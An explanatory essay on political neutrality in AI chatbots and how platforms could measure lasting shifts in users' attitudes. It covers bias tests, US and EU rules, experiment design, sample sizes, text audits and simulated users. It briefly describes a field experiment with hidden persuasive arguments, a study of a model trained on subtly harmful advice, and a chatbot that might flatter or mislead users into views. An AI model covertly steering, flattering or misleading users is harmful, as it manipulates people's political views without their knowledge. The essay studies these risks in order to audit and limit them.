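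The approximations can also conflict. A company with a politically mixed audience can't fully adopt both uniform neutrality, which requires the same answer for everyone, and reflective neutrality, which requires different answers for people who disagree.

Whether chatbots with opposing slants balance out across a population depends on how people choose between them. Suppose one chatbot raises its readers' support for a higher minimum wage by 4 points and another lowers it by 4 points. If everyone picks one at random, the effects cancel out among both supporters and opponents. If all the supporters choose the first and all the opponents choose the second, the gap between the two groups grows by 8 points.

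Before applying any of these, a developer has to decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues tested several models that are now old, and judged that questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. By the researchers' standard, it was neutral on questions that didn't call for neutrality, though someone who rejects the declaration would disagree.

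The decision to be neutral can't itself be neutral between all outlooks. Rudisill's example is a strict religious doctrine, described by John Stuart Mill, in which all human good consists of obedience. Its believers have no reason to accept a policy of tolerating many ways of life. Patten agrees that neutrality rests on values that are not neutral, but he doesn't think this makes it incoherent. A country can stay neutral in a war for a partisan reason, such as keeping an ally. Likewise, a company can treat its users' views equally because it believes that people should make up their own minds. It would have to admit that this is a value of its own, and that some of its users don't share it.

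### What companies and governments require

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of political bias that mainly measure neutrality of treatment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checks whether the model dismisses the user's view, inflames it, presents political opinions as its own, covers one side more fully than the other or refuses without good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides. It checks whether the model helps equally well with both, whether it acknowledges other perspectives and how often it refuses.

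These tests can detect a chatbot that writes a good speech for one side and a poor one for the other. They don't measure readers' attitudes, so a chatbot could get a perfect score while moving supporters of a policy 6 points and opponents 2. Comparing answers to liberal and conservative requests also may not reveal a preference for existing policy, because that preference can help either side.

The US government's rules are closer to neutrality of aim. Under the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers should not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model with an unintended slant could therefore comply with the instruction to developers. Intentions are also hard to check from outside, as Fisher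 and colleagues note. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 directs agencies to obtain documentation from suppliers, which may describe how a developer built a model but won't show how the model affects users' attitudes.

The European Union's AI Act has a rule that depends on effects, although its purpose is to prevent manipulation, not to secure neutrality. According to Tappin, it prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule unintentionally, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Tappin found no baseline for this comparison in the Act or its guidelines. A court would have to decide whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different version of the same AI or with some other source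 of information, and the verdict could depend on that choice.

### Neutrality by degree

If no informative answer can have exactly zero effect, a company might settle for a small effect. Fisher and colleagues support this by citing Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality. Both readings make sense if closeness to neutrality is meaningful only relative to a chosen baseline. For example, the wage answer in the earlier table is 1 point from neutral if the baseline is reading an encyclopedia entry, and 4 points if the baseline is reading nothing.

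Once a company has named a baseline, it can set a limit that works for any mix of readers. Suppose it requires that an answer move no group by more than 1 point in either direction. The average effect then can't exceed 1 point, whatever the groups' sizes, and the gap between any two groups can't change by more than 2 points. The company wouldn't need to know its audience's exact make-up or revise the answer whenever that changed.

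This is probably the most coherent version of neutrality of effect for a very large and mixed audience. But an answer that reports strong and surprising evidence may well move a group by more than 1 point, and the chatbot would then have to make the evidence sound weaker than it is to stay within the limit. The limit also covers only the groups that the company measures.

Dai and Xiao suggest keeping several measures of neutrality even when no system can satisfy them all, because they think dropping a measure ignores the people whose idea of neutrality it represents. They compare this with research on fairness in prediction, where some common definitions of fairness can all hold exactly only in special cases. One study of 18 real datasets found many models that came close to meeting several of these definitions at once.

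A company could follow this advice by publishing its scores for equal treatment alongside an answer's effect on each group and on the gap between them. Readers could then see when an answer treats both sides equally but changes one side's attitudes more. The company would still have to choose which answer to give, and it could advertise whichever score made it look best.

### Accuracy in place of neutrality

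Another option is to give up on neutral effects and require only that answers be accurate. If good evidence shows that a policy eliminates few jobs, a chatbot should say so, even if this helps the policy's supporters. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot required to give balanced answers might have to include poor information. Presenting weak and strong views as equals can also mislead readers about how much support each has.

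Accuracy rules out many bad answers but usually leaves more than one good one. In the history experiment, GPT-4o's liberal and conservative summaries were both accurate, so a company that promised only accuracy could have published either. Yet readers of the two versions ended up with different attitudes.

Accuracy also can't settle a question that depends on values. A chatbot can report how many jobs a higher minimum wage is likely to eliminate, but the evidence doesn't determine how many lost jobs would be too many. The chatbot can say this and explain how the answer depends on what the reader cares about, but it would still have to choose which considerations to mention and which to put first.

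### Judging influence by its process

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a chatbot's influence by comparing it with that of a process that people on different sides could accept as legitimate. They chose deliberative polls, which combine balanced briefings with group discussion. People don't have to agree in advance on which way attitudes should move, as long as they agree that deliberative polling is a good way to change one's mind.

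Under this standard, the target is whatever change deliberation produces, rather than zero change. Suppose deliberation lowers supporters' enthusiasm for a policy by 2 points and raises opponents' by 3. A chatbot would match the poll if it produced the same changes, even though they narrow the gap between the groups by 5 points. If it moved neither group, its effect would be neutral but would not match the poll. Hewitt and colleagues don't count it as a fault if deliberation moves one side more than the other.

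The proposal doesn't require an answer that has no effect, but it still involves value judgments. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". They also note that deliberative polling comes from a Western liberal tradition that people elsewhere may not share, and that their data came only from Americans. For a chatbot with users in many countries, the choice of process could be as controversial as the choice of baseline.

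Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last poll. A chatbot with newer or better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from an old poll, and it would score worse on the benchmark as a result.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares results, not the process that produced them. The chatbots moved people's attitudes in broadly similar directions as the polls did, but they may have done so in a different way. A chatbot that flattered or misled its users into the views that deliberation produces would score well, even though it had none of the qualities that make deliberation legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues recognize that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms. They advise developers against training models to match the polls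 and recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

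## How a platform could measure value drift among its users

To apply any standard for its chatbot's influence, a company must know how the chatbot changes its users' attitudes. *Aggregate value drift* is a lasting change that an AI system causes in the attitudes or values of its user population. Measuring it requires surveys, random assignment and far more people than most chatbot experiments have had.

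### Text, messages and attitudes

A company can monitor its model's answers, its users' messages or its users' attitudes. The answers are the easiest to monitor. Before releasing a new version, the company could have it write a thousand answers about the minimum wage, and might find that, unlike the old version, it mentions price rises first. That would reveal a change in the model's answers, but users might not respond to it.

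The company could also search its users' messages and count how many people ask for arguments against a higher minimum wage each month. But some of them may be supporters preparing for a debate, and users who have changed their minds about wages may never mention it to a chatbot.

Drift is a change in attitudes, so the company has to ask people what they think. But news and events also change attitudes, so a trend in the replies isn't enough to identify the cause. In the earlier example, an employer's record profits accounted for three of the four points that supporters had moved.

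A change in who uses the chatbot can create a trend even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose younger users average 60 on the minimum wage scale and older users average 40. If 70% of users are young, the overall average is 54. If older people then join until the two groups are the same size, the average falls to 50.

Surveying the same people each time avoids this problem, but their attitudes still respond to the news. Comparing them with non-users helps only partly, because chatbot users are younger and richer than other adults and may react to the same news differently, a problem that random assignment solves.

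### An experiment inside the product

Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment about basic income on their own chatbot platform. It included most of what a company would need to test a new version of its model.

The company would first recruit a panel of users who agree to answer political surveys and let researchers link their responses to the version of the chatbot they use. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might see persuasive information. The researchers also included questions about policies other than basic income in their weekly surveys, which makes it harder for participants to guess what a study is about.

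The panel should answer several surveys before the chatbot changes. In the field experiment, this period lasted four weeks. The researchers then formed blocks of 20 people with similar attitudes to basic income, trust in the platform and habits of use, and randomly assigned the people within each block to a version of the chatbot. This makes it less likely that one version gets more supporters of basic income by chance.

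Part of the panel would then get the new version, while a held-out group stayed on the old one for several months. Both groups would answer the same surveys, so if monthly questions about wages make people think harder about wages, that should happen in both. Members of the held-out group might still hear the new version's arguments from friends, which would make the measured effect slightly too small.

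Like the field experiment, this comparison can't detect a lean that both versions share. To find one, the company could add a third group whose chatbot answers political questions with an encyclopedia entry, or pay some randomly chosen panel members to stop using chatbots for a month.

The company should survey everyone again some time after the experiment ends, because a change counts as drift only if it lasts. Velez and colleagues planned to repeat their final survey four weeks later, but dropped the plan because the effect in the first survey was so small. A company that did the same would not learn whether small effects persist.

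The platform should also choose its main outcomes, its groups and the smallest effect it cares about before seeing any results. With 20 attitudes and four groups there are 80 effects to test, and about four of them will look statistically significant by chance even if the new version changes nothing. Velez and colleagues registered their plan before collecting outcome data and listed six departures from it. To detect a change in values, the platform should ask about broad priorities and about policies that the chatbot seldom discusses.

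Finally, the company should report the effect on each group and the difference between the effects, with a margin of error for each. In the field experiment, hidden persuasion moved people who trusted the platform by 0.060 SD and people who didn't by 0.021 SD. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), even though the first effect is nearly three times the second. If the company finds no effect, it should say how large an effect it could have missed.

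### How many people the panel needs

The smaller the effect, the more people the company needs to detect it. When an experiment compares two arms of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real effect of the specified size 80% of the time. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion produced an effect of 0.034 SD. For an effect of that size, the formula gives about 13,600 people per arm, or 27,200 in total.

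Detecting a difference between groups takes more people than detecting an average effect of the same size. Suppose half of the panel supports a higher minimum wage and half opposes it, and a new version moves supporters by 0.051 SD and opponents by 0.017 SD. The average effect and the difference between the groups are both 0.034 SD, but the difference has twice the standard error, so detecting it takes four times as many people, or about 54,300 per arm.

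A baseline survey reduces the number of people needed in both cases. Much of the variation in people's final replies comes from differences of opinion they had before the experiment, and the company can use the baseline replies to adjust for these. If the correlation between baseline and final replies is r, the company needs only 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the baseline survey.

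| Correlation between baseline and final replies | People per arm to detect an average effect of 0.034 SD | People per arm to detect a difference of 0.034 SD between two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline survey | 13,600 | 54,300 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 | 27,700 |
| 0.8 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 10,300 |

Several baseline surveys usually give a more precise estimate than one, because the noise in single replies partly averages out. Velez and colleagues used six earlier measures of each person's attitude to basic income, along with other traits, and the standard error of their estimate was 0.018 SD. Without this information, the standard error for the same 2,566 people would have been about 0.04 SD, so the baseline data improved precision roughly as much as recruiting four or five times as many people would have.

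Their experiment was still small for the effect it found. With a standard error of 0.018, it would detect a real effect of 0.034 SD only about 60% of the time, even with a one-sided test. To detect that effect 80% of the time with the standard two-sided test, about 5,600 people would have to complete the final survey.

The company also has to allow for people who drop out. In the field experiment, 19% didn't answer the final survey. At that rate, a company that needs 13,600 replies per arm has to start with about 16,800 people per arm. The participants were 51% registered Democrats and 16% registered Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. If one group is three times the size of the other, detecting a difference between them takes a third more people than if the groups were equal, so the company should recruit extra people from the smaller one.

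Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for each reply to the final survey, and 27,200 replies at that price would cost $272,000.

The experiment would need fewer people if the company assigned users to a version only when they first asked about the subject. Detecting an effect of 0.068 SD, the field experiment's estimate for people whom the hidden arguments reached, takes only 3,400 people per arm. Both arms will contain the same kinds of people, because users ask the question before they see an answer. The result would describe only people who ask, so the company would have to multiply it by the share of users who do to estimate the average effect across all users.

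### Auditing the text

Most monitoring so far has examined text, because researchers can generate thousands of answers without recruiting anyone. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write in Swedish about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. Most of the proposals came from online guides that match voters with parties. The researchers paired each proposal with 77 tasks, such as writing an essay, a speech or a social media post, and wrote neutral, supportive and opposing versions of each request. About 99% of the 148,302 responses were usable.

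Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each text either as a refusal or on a five-point scale from entirely supportive to entirely opposed. For each model, the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts received the same label when the request was neutral.

| Model | Supportive | Balanced | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
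| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

"Supportive" means agreeing with the proposal as worded. Some proposals are left-wing and others right-wing, so the table doesn't show which way a model leans politically. No model mainly opposed any proposal, but the wording of the requests may explain this. The study's example of a neutral request, for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already invites support.

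The models' political leanings are clearer from the content of the proposals they support or oppose. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), Grok averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83. Grok also took more conservative positions than the others on several questions about crime and deportation.

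Bruinsma and colleagues also compared each model's average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but the differences between parties were too small to rule out chance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence that most chatbots are near the centre of Swedish politics. That may be true, but a model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal and be closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, so the measure can't distinguish a centrist model from one that never takes a side.

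Another weakness is that the labels come from a single AI model. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two people to check, but the check isn't finished.

An audit like this is most useful for comparing versions of a model, because providers often update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, to see how much they differ by chance. An auditor who finds no change between versions should also report how large a change the audit could have missed.

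Kaplan tested small models for harmful tendencies, not political slant. A model trained on a mixture of good and subtly harmful medical advice behaved much like one trained only on good advice if it reasoned before answering, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Whatever they are measuring, auditors should therefore test a chatbot with every setting available to its users.

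Audits can also miss slant that depends on the user. The Swedish requests included no user history, but the Princeton audit found that memory changes ChatGPT's answers. The hidden persuasion in the field experiment would have been particularly hard to find because it was rare and its direction depended on the user, so part of the slant would have cancelled out in an average over all users.

Even a perfect audit measures only the text of the answers. As a next step for research, Bruinsma suggests studying how answers affect the way people vote.

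### Simulated users

A company could also try to predict drift by having language models play its users. For example, it could have them play a thousand supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage, show each one an answer and record how their stated views change. But models' stated views don't seem to change the way people's views do.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared language models with 526 Americans who had taken part in a deliberative event in 2019. They gave each model a real participant's party, age, education and ten other traits, and asked it to answer as that person before and after reading the event's balanced briefing. Five questions measured hostility towards people on the other side of politics, on a scale from 0 to 10.

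| Who answered | Change in hostility after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The attitudes of users simulated by GPT-5.1 shifted in the wrong direction, those simulated by three other models shifted five to seven times too far, and those simulated by DeepSeek hardly shifted. The simulations also failed to reproduce the difference between the parties. Real Republicans became less hostile by 0.37 points and real Democrats by 0.07, while GPT-5.1's simulated Republicans and Democrats both became more hostile by about 0.4.

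The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real participants discussed the issues as well as reading about them. But in another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, and both GPT-5.1 and Gemini still reported 0.75 points less hostility. A company that showed simulated users an answer about wages and saw a similar change could wrongly attribute it to the answer.

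Models also judge individual arguments differently from people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion and asked eight models whether each reply would have changed the poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. Some of these errors come from noise in the human data, since a poster may never have read a reply that would have persuaded them. But the models' answers matched one another much more than they matched people's, so averaging several models probably wouldn't help much.

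In another comparison, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models imitate 341 participants in an earlier experiment, using their demographic and personality traits. The simulated beliefs generally changed more than the participants' own had, and in 11 of the 12 models they moved more consistently towards the opinions shown. These were open models, most of them small, and more detailed descriptions of the participants might have given better results.

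Simulated experiments have another problem, which better descriptions of the simulated people may reduce but not eliminate. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model fills in whatever a description omits, and may do so differently depending on what the simulated person reads. Suppose a company describes a user only as a 40-year-old woman from Ohio. If she gets an answer favourable to a higher minimum wage, the model may play her as a Democrat, and if she gets an unfavourable one, as a Republican. The company would then unknowingly be comparing two kinds of people as well as two answers.

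The researchers suggest checking for this by asking simulated users about traits that an answer can't change, such as their race. If the replies differ between the two versions, the simulated people differ too. Adding relevant details to the descriptions of the users reduced the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse. Until models pass such checks, companies should use simulated users only for tasks such as finding confusing survey questions before real people see them.

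### What companies disclose and what EU law requires

No major AI company appears to have published a measurement of how its chatbot changes its users' attitudes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias cover only their models' text. Anthropic has also reported what users ask about, based on 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026. Velez and colleagues cite this report as finding that about 0.01% of conversations included a request for a voting recommendation. Such figures help estimate exposure, but they don't measure whether the answers changed anyone's views.

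On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to elections and fundamental rights.

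The Digital Services Act is worded broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote it as covering "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A chatbot that shifted voters' attitudes before an election could plausibly have such effects, but the Act doesn't require companies to survey their users.

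It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that its 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience, since many conversations don't involve a web search. They think the risk assessment could cover the chat function as a related system, but the Commission hasn't settled this.

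The designation also brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that helps supervise ChatGPT, describes two routes. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, and those who pass a separate vetting process can get other data to study systemic risks. Neither route will produce evidence of drift if the company has never measured its users' attitudes.

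Experience with social media platforms suggests that risk reports alone may reveal little. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes a system that relies on platforms to assess themselves, and calls its record in three recent elections "sobering". Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examines two rounds of risk reports and calls for indicators that outsiders can use to check whether a platform's measures work. One such indicator could be how much a new model version changes each group's attitudes.

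The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must consider a wider list of risks, such as harm to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each risk could arise. A company could meet the manipulation requirement by testing how well its model persuades people when instructed to, but this test wouldn't detect an unintended slant that moves attitudes slightly over many months.

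### Privacy, judgement and the temptation to steer

A drift study has to record people's political attitudes, which many users would rather keep from an AI company. EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data, so the company would need explicit consent or another specific legal ground. The chatbot could also tailor its answers to a user's views if it had access to her survey replies.

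A panel limits this risk because the company needs replies from only tens of thousands of volunteers, not from every user. A university could store the replies under code numbers and publish averages for large groups, and the company would tell it only which version each person was assigned. Volunteers may still differ from other users. People who know they are in a study of political influence may also be more on guard, as the experiment with warnings of bias suggests. The measured effect could therefore be smaller than the effect on most users.

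Deciding which drift is bad is harder. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the history experiment's results in its public database of AI incidents, under the title *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions*. The entry's AI-generated explanation counts the shift in opinion itself as harm to communities. By that reasoning, a chatbot that persuaded people that vaccines are safe would also be causing an incident. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the DSA's list of risks "broad and ambiguous", so the law offers little help.

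A company can measure drift before people agree on which changes are bad. It could commit to investigating any version that moves a group by more than, say, 0.05 SD, checking whether the answers were inaccurate, omitted important considerations or misled anyone. If the group moved because the new version corrected a common mistake, the company could publish that explanation and leave the answers alone. People would still disagree about some cases, but they would know how far the group had moved.

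Measuring drift also makes it easier for a company to steer its users. A company that can detect a shift of 0.034 SD can test three accurate answers about a policy and choose the one that shifts readers in its preferred direction. Users would have no way of noticing. AI companies also have political interests, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied it. Even a company that only wanted to reduce drift might train its model to avoid changing anyone's views, which would mean playing down strong evidence.

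The company could promise never to use attitude data in training, but outsiders would have trouble checking. A safer arrangement would have an outside auditor choose the outcomes, assign the versions at random, hold the survey replies and publish every result, including those that reflect badly on the company. The company would learn each group's average effect when everyone else did, and would never see which individuals changed their attitudes. It could still use the published averages to influence users, but critics would have the same figures and could ask why it kept a version that favoured one side.

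An auditor needs independence as well as data. One that the company pays and can replace has reason to avoid awkward findings, so a regulator or a group of universities might be a better choice. The auditor would also need the company's cooperation, because only the company can give randomly chosen users a different version of its chatbot.

Researchers can do some of this work without the companies' permission. Velez and colleagues did so on their own platform, though it couldn't reproduce everything in the companies' products. Researchers could also pay people to use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for several months, randomly assign each person one of the three, and survey them before and after. This would test the products people use, but it would miss any slant that all three share.
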